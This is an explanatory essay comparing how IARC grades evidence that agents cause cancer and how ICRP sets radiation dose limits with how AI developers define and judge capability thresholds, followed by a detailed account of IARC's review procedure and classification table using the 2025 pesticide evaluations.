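# How IARC classifies carcinogens and ICRP sets radiation dose limits, and what AI capability panels could take from them

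## Hazards, risks and limits: what the two bodies do and why AI policy looks to them

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) convenes scientists who judge how strong the evidence is that something causes cancer. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) recommends how much radiation people may receive. Neither body can make law, but much of the world's law on carcinogens and radiation draws on their expert judgements. Developers of advanced AI now face similar questions about whether a given model could help someone build a biological weapon and how capable a model may become before it needs stronger safeguards. They mostly answer both questions themselves.

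### The two bodies

IARC, the cancer agency of the World Health Organization, was founded in 1965 and is based in Lyon. It soon received requests for lists of known and suspected carcinogens. In 1970 an advisory committee recommended that experts prepare a compendium, and IARC's Governing Council agreed the following year. The resulting series, now called the IARC Monographs, began with chemicals but now covers much more. In the Preamble, the rulebook for the series, IARC (2019) uses the word "agent" for any chemical, physical or biological entity under review, and also for circumstances of exposure such as working as a painter. A separate Working Group, a temporary panel of independent scientists, writes each volume and sorts the agents into groups by strength of evidence. The Working Group makes no recommendations on regulation or legislation, which IARC regards as the responsibility of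 governments.

ICRP is older than IARC and less official. Radiologists founded it in 1928, and it belongs to no government or UN agency. According to ICRP's *Governance* page, it is a registered charity in England and Wales with a secretariat in Ottawa and a community of about 350 experts from around 40 countries. Task Groups of volunteers draft its reports under four standing committees, which deal with effects, doses, medicine and application. A Main Commission, whose members are also the charity's trustees, approves every report before publication. ICRP says that legislation in most countries adheres closely to its recommendations and that the International Atomic Energy Agency draws heavily on them for its basic safety standards. It also says that its system rests on both the science of radiation exposure and value judgements that reflect societal expectations, ethics and experience.

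### Hazard, risk and limit

A hazard is something that can cause a given harm under some circumstances. Risk is the probability and size of that harm at a stated level of exposure. A limit is a level of exposure that somebody has decided people should not exceed.

IARC classes X-rays as carcinogenic to humans. This classification identifies a hazard, and it holds whether a hospital radiographer works beside the machine all day or never enters the room. The radiographer's risk depends on dose, which radiation protection measures in sieverts, a unit weighted for biological effect. ICRP uses a round figure of 5 per cent extra risk of fatal cancer per sievert and assumes that risk is proportional to dose. On that assumption, a year in which the radiographer receives 20 millisieverts (0.02 sieverts) adds a lifetime risk of 0.02 × 0.05, or about one in a thousand. ICRP recommends a limit of 20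 millisieverts a year for workers, averaged over five years, and one millisievert a year for members of the public. No experiment could have produced these limits, because they depend on a judgement about how much risk a worker may reasonably bear and how much less a member of the public should bear.

IARC works at the hazard end of this sequence, where it assesses whether an agent can cause cancer. Its groups grade the strength of the evidence, so an agent in the highest group may still pose a small risk to most people. IARC names hazards even where the risk looks low, because low exposures may be very widespread and because nobody knows the exposure of many populations. A Working Group may describe how cancer rates rise with exposure within the range of the available data, but it may not extrapolate to lower exposures or from animals to people. The Monographs already followed this approach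 when their title still included the word "risks", which IARC changed to "hazards" in 2019.

ICRP takes the hazard as given and decides how much exposure is too much. To do so, it has to extrapolate to low doses, which IARC's Working Groups are not permitted to do, and decide what level of risk is tolerable. An AI panel modelled on IARC would only report a finding about the evidence. A panel modelled on ICRP would set a numerical limit, so it would need some standing to make value judgements on other people's behalf.

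### Capability thresholds and who sets them

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which stronger safeguards or other measures become necessary. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve developers that have published such policies. Later policies followed the pattern of Anthropic's first version, from 2023. Anthropic paired levels of capability with safeguards and promised to pause development if the safeguards were not ready in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels, "High" capability, which could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical" capability, which could open unprecedented new ones.

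The companies write these thresholds and decide when a model has crossed one. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Legislators have mostly built on this arrangement rather than replaced it. California requires large developers to publish a framework, which they write themselves, and can fine them up to $1 million for violating it, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes.

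*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) compares wording from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The three texts are most similar on chemical and biological weapons. The table summarizes each text, with Anthropic's entry updated to its July version.

| Company and version | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | The model can replace scarce experts: with it, a well-resourced team could design and deploy a novel weapon that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists |
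| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | The model gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift that results in additional expected harm "at severe scale" | None |

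"Uplift" in Google DeepMind's entry means how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI model than without it. The company has since moved to version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which adds a tier of "tracked" levels below the critical ones for risks that are significant but not severe. Chemical and biological weapons are among the domains with a tracked level.

In the lower column the three companies mean roughly the same thing, though Anterola and colleagues caution that only the wording has converged. The companies' practice supports this. Anthropic provisionally declared in May 2025, as a precaution, that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its lower threshold. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High later that year while saying that it lacked definitive evidence. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the level. These were different models, and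 the verdicts may all have been right, but an outsider cannot tell from the wording how much of the difference came from the models and how much from the caution of the people judging them.

The upper column is less settled. Anthropic's April text described a model that could "significantly help" moderately resourced, expert-backed teams. The company then conceded that many existing models already met that description if it was read literally, and said it would probably revise it. The present wording was in force by 8 July, with notes on the team's funding, its training, and what it could have done with only the best AI models of 2023. The comparison by Anterola and colleagues came out twelve days later and quoted the April text. OpenAI's baseline for its lower threshold is the tools of 2021. A panel asked whether a model had "crossed the threshold" would first have to establish which company's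 threshold was meant, and which version of it.

The texts diverge completely on cybersecurity, because Anthropic has no threshold there. Anterola and colleagues describe how two models took the same test in April 2026, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all the steps in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classed it as High and added safeguards and a restricted-access programme. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all the steps in 6 of 10 attempts, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold for this result to trigger. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability, its upper level, in an unreleased model called Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls.

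### Why outsiders struggle to check them

Anterola and colleagues conclude that companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification, and that reliance on internal, proprietary tests makes it difficult for third parties to verify whether a threshold has been crossed. Stelling and colleagues, at the risk-management group SaferAI, reached a compatible result by scoring twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would tolerate. The frameworks used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" where they could have given measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement. It covers what companies have written down, which may differ from what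 they do.

Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a threshold has been passed. Google DeepMind accepts that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

Precise wording helps, but it does not always settle whether a threshold has been met. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. One nearly numerical way to meet it is for AI capabilities to progress at double the rate expected without significant help from AI, with automation plausibly accounting for much of the doubling. METR examined the question with access to Anthropic's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed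 the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures, just below the doubling, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed". Readers could not check this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers. On 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected of future models.

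### Two tasks for a panel

A capability panel is a group of experts asked to make such judgements instead of the companies or alongside them. It could be given either of two tasks. It could classify a model, judging whether the model has a defined capability and how good the evidence is. Or it could set a threshold, the level of ability at which stronger safeguards should begin. The European Union and the United Nations already have scientific panels on AI, but having a panel does not settle which of the two tasks is needed.

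Classifying a model resembles IARC's work. A dangerous capability is a hazard in the strict sense, something able to cause harm under some circumstances, and a finding that a model has it leaves open how much harm will follow. That depends on who can use the model and under what controls, which is the counterpart of exposure. Anterola and colleagues make the link explicit for cyberattacks. For each type of attack they estimate expected yearly harm as

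E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm per success. They subtract the harm expected without AI, add up the differences across types of attack, and scale the total by a factor for the form of release, with open public access through the developer's interface set at 1. For a model as capable as Mythos Preview, public access comes out at about $68 billion of added harm a year. To bring that below $1 billion, a benchmark borrowed from California's statute, a developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5 per cent of the public level. The inputs are the researchers' own rough estimates, and they offer the dollar figures as illustration. The structure of the calculation is more useful than its result, since it shows one and the same capability producing very different risks under different conditions of release.

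Fixing a threshold is closer to ICRP's work, because it requires a view on how much risk is tolerable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, proposed that companies state that view openly, drawing on industries that already do so. American aviation authorities want the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing kept to one in a billion per flight-hour, and Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. Estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for a company to apply such figures directly, so Koessler and colleagues recommend using a tolerable level of risk to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on those thresholds, which are easier to test. ICRP similarly sets its limits in terms of dose because a badge can record a radiographer's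 dose, while nobody can measure an individual's cancer risk. Koessler and colleagues add that regulators, rather than companies, are the most legitimate actors to choose the tolerable level.

Their precedents come from the nuclear, maritime, aviation and space industries, and those of Stelling and colleagues from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Neither group names IARC or ICRP among its starting models. Yet an aviation target depends on engineers being able to estimate how often a component fails, and some AI risks have no comparable record. Anterola and colleagues note that the number of sophisticated modern biological attacks is effectively zero, so any estimate of success rates is structured expert opinion that no data can correct. IARC and ICRP have spent decades developing procedures for drawing defensible conclusions from incomplete and indirect evidence. But they had cancers to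 count in exposed workers, patients and laboratory animals, and a panel on AI-enabled biological weapons would have no equivalent.

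## How an IARC Working Group reviews an agent, from nomination to publication

IARC classifies agents through a long procedure with one short meeting in the middle. For example, scientists recommended the weedkiller atrazine for review in March 2024, a Working Group classified it in November 2025, and IARC expected to publish the full volume in late 2026 or early 2027. The Working Group met for eight days, in a session called Meeting 140 that also covered the weedkiller alachlor and the fungicide vinclozolin. It worked under the 2019 Preamble, which IARC had revised on the advice of 21 experts from nine countries.

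### Choosing what to review

In its July newsletter, IARC (2026) invites the public, scientists, health agencies and other organizations to nominate agents, each using an online form with a declaration of interests. Since 1984, IARC has convened an Advisory Group about every five years to sort through the nominations. It has invited the public to nominate since 2003.

The latest Advisory Group, 28 scientists from 22 countries, met in Lyon in March 2024. *Advisory Group recommendations on priorities for the IARC Monographs* (Berrington de González, Masten and colleagues, 2024) describes how they ranked more than 200 candidates, some of them left over from a similar meeting in 2019. They looked for evidence that people encounter the agent today, and for enough cancer research to support a new or changed classification. IARC divides that research into three evidence streams: cancer in humans,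 cancer in experimental animals, and the mechanisms by which an agent could cause cancer. Evidence in any one stream could justify giving priority to an agent that IARC had never reviewed. If IARC had already reviewed the agent, the advisers considered whether new studies might change its classification. They gave high priority to atrazine, which a Working Group had found unclassifiable in 1998. They gave glyphosate no priority because they saw no sign that the existing evidence would change its classification.

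IARC then picks agents from the list, considering the available studies and current public health priorities. It may choose an agent that is not on the list if a new hazard emerges or an old classification urgently needs review. The list has more than 100 high-priority entries, far more than the programme can handle. IARC scheduled three meetings in 2026, covering seven agents. The advisers pointed out that no Working Group had reviewed a pesticide since 2015, and that 19 high-priority recommendations for pesticides had built up.

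IARC reviews an agent only if people are exposed to it and some evidence already suggests that it causes cancer, according to *The IARC Monographs* (Samet, Chiu and colleagues, 2019), an article by IARC staff and the experts who advised on the new Preamble. By 2019, Working Groups had evaluated more than 1,000 agents and found slightly more than half of them at least possibly carcinogenic. Because IARC chose those agents partly on suspicion that they cause cancer, we can learn little from that proportion about chemicals in general.

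### A year's notice

IARC announces which agents it will review about a year before the meeting. On 23 September 2024, 13 months before Meeting 140 opened, IARC's *Preliminary List of Agents* (2024) named the three pesticides to be reviewed, and its *Call for Data* (2024) asked for references to relevant studies. A Call for Experts accompanies these notices and closes about eight months before the meeting, but IARC finds most members through its own literature searches. It chooses people for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and tries to include a range of scientific approaches. For Meeting 140 it recruited 22 scientists from 12 countries. Members serve as individuals, and IARC's *List of Participants* (2025) gives their employers only for identification.

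| Stage | Timing under the Preamble | Meeting 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory Group recommends priorities | About every 5 years | March 2024 |
| IARC announces the agents and calls for data and experts | About 1 year before the meeting | 23 September 2024 |
| Requests to attend as an Observer close | About 4 months before | 26 May 2025 |
| IARC posts participants' names and interests | About 2 months before | September 2025 |
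| Call for Data closes | About 1 month before | 22 September 2025 |
| Working Group meets | About 8 days | 28 October to 4 November 2025 |
| IARC publishes a summary | 2 to 4 weeks after | 21 November 2025 |
| IARC publishes the full volume | About 9 months after | Expected late 2026 or early 2027 |

IARC posts participants' names early so that outsiders can report undeclared conflicts of interest. Interested parties can also use the list to decide whom to approach, so IARC forbids Observers and third parties to lobby participants at any time and asks participants to report every such contact.

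### What counts as evidence

A Working Group may use only publicly available evidence. For the three evidence streams, that normally means studies published or accepted by a journal or other open scientific outlet. Other public documents, such as government reports and doctoral theses, qualify if their content is final and they give enough detail to judge the methods and results. IARC requires this to make reviews transparent and to keep premature findings out of them.

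The rule causes a problem with pesticides and medicines, because regulators may hold relevant studies that never reached the scientific literature. IARC's *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019) discusses this problem. The Advisory Group preferred to keep the rule and add a way to make such studies public, rather than let Working Groups read them in confidence. IARC now gives regulators, and companies through their regulators, the chance to release unpublished studies before the Call for Data closes. Even then, the Working Group may consider a study only if enough of it is public for an independent reader to judge its quality, its results, and whether anyone has reported selectively, for example by releasing only some experiments from a larger set.

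IARC's questions and answers on Meeting 140 (IARC, 2025) list 14 documents, the oldest from 1981, that the Working Group obtained from the website of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Most are reviews of unpublished reports, including one of an 18-month study in mice by the chemical company Monsanto. These documents, which critics can also look up, let the members take account of tests that companies had run for regulators. The rule's weakness is that a study its owner keeps confidential has no influence on the classification, whatever its results.

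### From the literature search to the drafts

The review has five steps.

1. **Finding the studies.** IARC's scientific staff, the Secretariat, search databases such as PubMed, with a librarian's help in designing the searches. Members of the Working Group suggest refinements and add studies from other sources, such as the reference lists of earlier reviews.
2. **Screening them.** The staff read titles and abstracts and remove papers that meet exclusion criteria fixed in advance, for example because they contain no original data. The members check this work, read the remaining papers in full and record their reasons for any exclusion.
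3. **Judging their quality.** The members assess the design, methods and reporting of each study, and may give some studies more weight than others.
4. **Describing them.** The members summarize each study's main features and results in text or tables. Their own comments on its strengths and limitations go in square brackets, so that a reader can tell them from what the study's authors reported.
5. **Weighing the evidence.** The members grade each stream and then combine the grades into one classification.

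*Revised Preamble for the IARC Monographs*, a poster by Schubauer-Berigan (2019) on behalf of the programme, places the first four steps in the months before the meeting. Under IARC's *Instructions for Authors* (2021), each Working Group member receives a writing assignment with a deadline and reviews sections by other members. At least two people from the same subgroup generally check each draft, and they must have had no part in finding, extracting or reviewing the studies in it.

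IARC does not require Working Group members to score studies on a standard checklist. Samet and colleagues explain that the advisers preferred criteria adapted to each kind of evidence, and wanted each Working Group to write down the basis for its judgements. Adapting the criteria suits a programme that reviews viruses and occupations as well as chemicals. But it also makes the judgements depend heavily on who the members are, and two competent groups could weigh the same study differently.

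### The meeting

The members spend the first part of the meeting in four subgroups. Three of these each cover one evidence stream, where they review the drafts, agree on a joint version and propose a grade for the strength of the evidence. The fourth describes who is exposed to the agent and examines how well the most important human studies measured that exposure, but it doesn't propose a grade.

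In the last part of the meeting, the whole Working Group sits in plenary session. Each subgroup presents its text and proposed grade, which the plenary can revise before adopting. Epidemiologists therefore have a say in grading animal experiments, and toxicologists in grading studies of patients. The Meeting Chair then proposes an overall classification, and the plenary decides. The Chair is a member of the group and is chosen by IARC, but the group endorses that choice on the first day and may suggest someone else.

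IARC deliberately recruits people who have published on the agent, so the group must assess studies by some of its own members. Someone unconnected with a study must write or review its summary, and someone unconnected with it must lead the discussion, first in the subgroup and again in plenary. Samet and colleagues call the risk that members will favour their own work "careerism". They say that decades of experience have shown the vast majority of members to be fair, and they rely on review by progressively larger groups to limit the influence of the exceptions. Members may still speak about their own studies and take part in the evaluation.

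Other attendees have fewer rights. Experts with a conflict of interest may contribute knowledge but may not take part in the evaluation. Representatives of health agencies and Observers from interested organizations speak only when a chair invites them to. IARC staff join discussions and may draft text at a chair's request, but during the evaluation they may only explain what the Preamble means.

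### How a Working Group settles disagreements

A Working Group aims for consensus, by which IARC means broad agreement, not necessarily unanimity. If the members' views are unclear, the Chair may poll them. If they still differ substantially, the classification follows the consensus, and the volume may summarize the alternative interpretations, the scientific case for each, and how much support each had.

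The group has no duty to include that summary, so a reader who finds no dissent in a volume cannot tell whether everyone agreed or a minority went unrecorded. A record of dissent can be brief. The 2024 Advisory Group used a one-sentence footnote to report that a minority of its members opposed evaluating obesity because it does not come from outside the body. For atrazine, The New Lede's *EPA dismisses new cancer warning on atrazine, echoing Syngenta criticisms* (2025) quotes a Working Group member, Daniele Mandrioli, describing a "strong consensus".

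Once the plenary has adopted the text, it belongs to the whole group and no section has a named author. The Secretariat verifies and edits it for publication. A short summary of the findings appears within weeks, usually in *The Lancet Oncology*.

### The dispute over closed deliberation

Outsiders can see who took part, what interests they declared, how the staff searched for studies and how the group explained its conclusion. The discussion is private. IARC does not release working papers or later drafts, and its *Request for Observer Status* (2024) requires Observers to sign a confidentiality undertaking.

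Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people and organizations with an interest in weakening the influence of the classifications. In May 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, published *IARC's Precautionary Science*, a monograph by Nathan Schachtman, counsel at the law firm UB Greensfelder. Schachtman objects that IARC keeps its deliberations confidential, discloses neither votes nor drafts, and does not put its reports through public peer review. He also argues that the classifications generate lawsuits, and suggests that American officials consider withdrawing funding from the programme. Companies that face such lawsuits would gain if judges gave IARC's findings less weight.

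The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical manufacturers, made a related complaint about the 2019 Preamble. It wanted IARC to open each volume to public comment and independent peer review before publication, and to make its Director responsible for ensuring that the revisions answered the comments. The Council's paper *The Revised IARC Monographs Preamble Fails to Meet Current Scientific Benchmarks* accuses IARC of a double standard because Working Groups generally rely on studies that have passed independent peer review, but IARC does not submit its own volumes to such review.

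IARC's own rules confirm many of the facts in these complaints, whatever the critics' motives. IARC argues that releasing drafts would give an incomplete and possibly misleading impression of a consensus that takes a full week to develop. The experts who advised on the Preamble defend the internal peer review. They say that a few colleagues review every draft, then the subgroup, and finally the entire Working Group, and they consider this more rigorous than the review of a typical journal article.

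IARC and the Council mean different things by peer review. IARC's reviewers did not write the draft they are checking, but they share responsibility for the finished volume. By the plenary stage, many of them specialize in a different field from the one the draft covers. The Council wants reviewers from outside the group, who would have no part in the consensus and could point out something all the members had overlooked. More rounds of review among the members cannot provide that outside view. IARC showed that it can handle outside comment in 2018, when more than 30 individuals and institutions responded to its consultation on the Preamble. Consulting on every volume would take longer and would let interested parties press for changes after the meeting had ended. Review by a few independent scientists would carry less of that risk.

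IARC's argument about drafts does not justify withholding the result of a final poll, because the poll would come at the end of the week's deliberation. The argument for withholding how each member voted is stronger. The New Lede reports that, according to documents from litigation over atrazine, its manufacturer Syngenta hired a detective agency to investigate scientists on a federal advisory panel. Working Group members have reason to want protection from such treatment. Publishing the totals without names would keep that protection and fit the existing provision for indicating how much support each interpretation had.

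Industry can also observe the meetings. *Carcinogenicity of talc and acrylonitrile*, the summary of a meeting in June 2024, discloses that one Observer was a paid consultant to two industry groups and attended on their behalf. Companies can therefore learn how a Working Group argues, but the public learns little from their presence because of the confidentiality undertaking.

Another complaint is about the wait for the full volume. After Meeting 140, the EPA called it irresponsible to announce a classification in a two-page article a year or more before the details. The EPA's own reviews had concluded that the evidence did not link atrazine to cancer in people. Samantaroy (2026), in *US EPA dismisses WHO Cancer Agency Determination that Widely Used Herbicide is*, reports that the agency told Health Policy Watch that nobody could meaningfully review how IARC had reached its conclusions. The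 EPA contrasted this with the five meetings of independent scientific advisers it held on atrazine's cancer potential between 2009 and 2011.

The EPA overstated its case, because on the day of the announcement IARC also published questions and answers that identify the two main human studies of atrazine, explain why the group did not draw a firmer conclusion from them, and list the EPA documents it used. An informed critic could start work with that information. But the study-by-study assessments appear only in the volume, and IARC has been missing its nine-month target for publishing volumes by a growing margin. IARC (2025) announced the publication of Volume 136 in June 2025, a year after the meeting. Volume 137 was published 15 months after its meeting, and Volume 138 took 16 months.

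## How IARC combines three kinds of evidence into one classification

The Working Group at Meeting 140 classified atrazine in two steps. The members graded the evidence in each of the three streams, then used a table in the Preamble to convert the combination of grades into a classification. The result was Group 2A, "probably carcinogenic to humans". The second step is nearly mechanical and most of the expert judgement goes into the grades, so anyone who disputes a classification will usually have to dispute one of the grades.

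### Grading each stream

IARC uses the same four grades for cancer in humans and cancer in experimental animals, but defines them differently.

| Grade | Cancer in humans | Cancer in experimental animals |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Studies show a positive association, and the group can rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence | The agent causes malignant tumours, or a suitable combination of benign and malignant ones, in two species or in two independent studies of one species |
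| Limited | A causal explanation is credible, but the group cannot rule out chance, bias or confounding | The data suggest an effect but fall short, for example because they come from a single experiment or show only benign tumours |
| Inadequate | The studies are too weak or inconsistent to support a conclusion either way, or there are none | Major limitations prevent a conclusion either way, or there are no data |
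| Suggesting lack of carcinogenicity | Several high-quality studies, covering the full range of known human exposure, consistently show no association | Well-conducted studies in both sexes of at least two species find no effect |

A single good study can also provide sufficient animal evidence if both sexes of one species develop tumours. The fourth grade applies only to the cancers, populations and exposures that researchers have studied, and according to the Preamble, human studies can never exclude a very small risk.

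Mechanistic evidence can be strong, limited or inadequate. "Strong" means that results from several experimental systems agree, not that the agent is potent. Working Groups look mainly for ten "key characteristics of carcinogens", which experts at an IARC workshop in 2012 derived from known human carcinogens. These characteristics include damaging DNA, causing chronic inflammation, suppressing the immune system and altering how cells multiply or die, according to *Mapping assays to the key characteristics of carcinogens to support decision-making*. Strong evidence can raise a classification most when it comes from exposed people, less when it comes from human cells or tissues, and least when it comes from experimental systems such as rodents.

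Mechanistic studies can also show that an agent works in the same way as a class of agents that already includes a known or probable carcinogen. If they show that the agent causes tumours in animals through a mechanism that doesn't operate in people, the group discounts those tumours.

### Chance, bias and confounding

A study can find more cancer among exposed people even if the exposure is harmless. The Preamble uses "chance, bias, and confounding" as shorthand for the possible reasons.

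In a small study, one or two extra cases that occur by chance can look like an effect. Researchers express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range of values around the result that random variation could easily produce.

Bias comes from the way researchers select participants or measure exposure and disease. *Establishing environmental causes of childhood cancer* (Pasqual, Kunzmann and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from IARC's 2025 review of automotive gasoline. Some studies had asked parents about their contact with gasoline before or after a child's birth. Parents of a child with leukaemia may try harder to remember such contact than other parents, which would inflate the association. Other researchers avoided this problem by measuring how far each family lived from a service station, but most of them studied childhood leukaemia as a whole rather than acute lymphoblastic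 leukaemia, the type in question. The Working Group graded the human evidence for that type as limited.

Confounding occurs when another factor is linked to both the exposure and the disease. If farm workers who sprayed more alachlor also smoked more, smoking could produce an association between alachlor and laryngeal cancer. *Carcinogenicity of atrazine, alachlor, and vinclozolin* (Cattley, De Roos and colleagues, 2025), the published summary of Meeting 140, describes a large study of pesticide applicators that adjusted for smoking, alcohol and other pesticides. Laryngeal cancer rose strongly with exposure to alachlor, and the adjustment did not change the result. The Working Group still graded the evidence as limited. It could not rule out chance, because this was a single finding for a cancer that researchers do not commonly associate with pesticides.

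The human evidence on atrazine came from two studies that compared lymphoma patients with people without the disease. An association appeared only in non-Hodgkin lymphomas with a particular rearrangement of two chromosomes. For these, the combined odds ratio was 2.03, meaning the odds of having been exposed were about twice as high among the patients. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.12 to 3.68, which excludes 1, the value for no association, so the result is statistically significant by the usual convention. The Working Group was satisfied that bias and confounding did not explain the association, but it did not rule out chance.

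The group therefore asked for more than ordinary statistical significance. The Preamble sets no numerical threshold for "reasonable confidence" and doesn't specify how many studies are needed, though it says a single study in one population is almost never enough. It tells members to consider how strong and consistent an association is, whether risk rises with exposure, and whether the finding fits known biology.

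### From three grades to one classification

The table below condenses the Preamble's rule. Unless it says otherwise, "strong" means strong evidence that the agent has key characteristics of carcinogens.

| Cancer in humans | Cancer in animals | Mechanisms | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Any grade | Any grade | Group 1 |
| Limited or inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in exposed people | Group 1 |
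| Limited | Sufficient | Strong in human cells or experimental systems, limited, or inadequate | Group 2A |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in human cells or tissues | Group 2A |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Strong, in any setting | Group 2A |
| Limited or inadequate | Any grade | Strong evidence that the agent belongs to a class with a member in Group 1 or 2A | Group 2A |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Limited or inadequate | Group 2B |
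| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong in experimental systems, limited, or inadequate | Group 2B |
| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Strong, in any setting | Group 2B |
| Limited | Sufficient | Strong evidence that the animal mechanism does not operate in humans | Group 2B |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong evidence that the animal mechanism does not operate in humans | Group 3 |
| All other combinations | | | Group 3 |

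IARC classifies agents largely by counting three findings: limited evidence of cancer in humans, sufficient evidence in animals, and strong evidence that the agent has key characteristics of carcinogens. One of these findings generally puts an agent in Group 2B. Two put it in Group 2A if at least one comes from people or human cells. Sufficient evidence in humans puts it in Group 1 regardless of the other evidence.

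All three pesticides at Meeting 140 had sufficient animal evidence and strong mechanistic evidence from experimental systems. Atrazine had caused mammary and uterine cancers in female rats, and alachlor and vinclozolin had each caused tumours in both rats and mice. The human evidence was limited for atrazine and alachlor, so the Working Group put them in Group 2A. Only a few human studies had examined vinclozolin, and their results were largely null. The Working Group graded that evidence as inadequate, so it put vinclozolin in Group 2B.

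The next table applies the rule again with one grade changed and the other two left as they were.

| Changed grade | Atrazine or alachlor (now 2A) | Vinclozolin (now 2B) |
|---|---|---|
| Human evidence sufficient | 1 | 1 |
| Human evidence limited | No change | 2A |
| Human evidence inadequate | 2B | No change |
| Animal evidence limited | No change | No change |
| Mechanistic evidence limited | No change | No change |
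| Mechanistic evidence strong in human cells or tissues | No change | 2A |
| Mechanistic evidence strong in exposed people | 1 | 1 |
| Strong evidence that the animal mechanism does not operate in humans | 2B | 3 |

None of the three classifications would change if either the animal or the mechanistic grade fell to "limited". Atrazine would move down to 2B if its human evidence were graded "inadequate", so a critic who wants it in a lower group would do best to challenge the two lymphoma studies. IARC now gives mechanisms enough weight that vinclozolin could move up two groups without any new study of cancer in people, if researchers found strong evidence of key characteristics in people exposed to it.

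A single group number can obscure differences in the evidence for each type of cancer. IARC grades the human evidence separately for each type, and the highest grade determines the classification. Atrazine has limited evidence for one form of lymphoma and inadequate evidence for every other cancer the Working Group considered. Gasoline is in Group 1 because of the evidence that it causes bladder cancer and a form of leukaemia in adults, while the evidence on childhood leukaemia is weaker.

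### Departing from the rule

The Preamble allows a Working Group, in exceptional cases, to choose a different group from the one the table indicates if it gives a clear rationale, because the table may not cover every relevant factor. The Preamble does not define what counts as exceptional, and the chosen group can be higher or lower than the one indicated.

Before 2019, human and animal studies determined a preliminary classification and mechanistic evidence could only move it up or down, so Working Groups had to adjust classifications more often. The 2019 Preamble put mechanistic studies on a par with the other two streams, which *Evidential Proximity, Independence, and the evaluation of carcinogenicity* suggests is perhaps its main innovation. *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent, timely* reports that IARC raised the dioxin TCDD to Group 1 in 1997 because animal and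 mechanistic data supported limited human data. The second row of the combination table now covers that situation. According to its list of classified agents (IARC, 2019), IARC also moved the weedkiller amitrole down to Group 3 with support from "other relevant data", a heading that included mechanisms.

Writing such cases into the table made the results more predictable and left the clause for cases nobody had foreseen. A reader who knows the grades can see when a group has departed from the table and, because the group must give reasons, can check its explanation.

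### Why Group 3 does not mean safe

Group 3, "not classifiable as to its carcinogenicity to humans", holds agents that do not fit in any other group. The Preamble says that placement in Group 3 is not a determination of safety and often means that there are significant gaps in research. The group includes agents that nobody has tested adequately. It also includes agents that cause tumours only in animals, by a mechanism that does not operate in humans, if no other evidence supports a higher group.

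Pasqual and colleagues count 135 agents in Group 1, 98 in Group 2A and 329 in Group 2B. A copy of IARC's table in Certifico's *List agents classified by the IARC Monographs* (2021) lists 497 agents in Group 3 as of November 2021.

Until 2019, IARC had a separate Group 4 for agents that were "probably not carcinogenic to humans". When IARC merged it into Group 3 that year, it contained only caprolactam, a raw material for nylon. IARC's 1999 evaluation of caprolactam, reproduced in the chemical safety database IPCS INCHEM, had no human studies to draw on and relied on evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity in animals. In the main experiment, according to the German toxicological review *ε-Caprolactam*, American researchers fed the chemical to rats and mice for two years, at up to 1.5 per cent of the feed for the mice, and it caused no cancer in either species.

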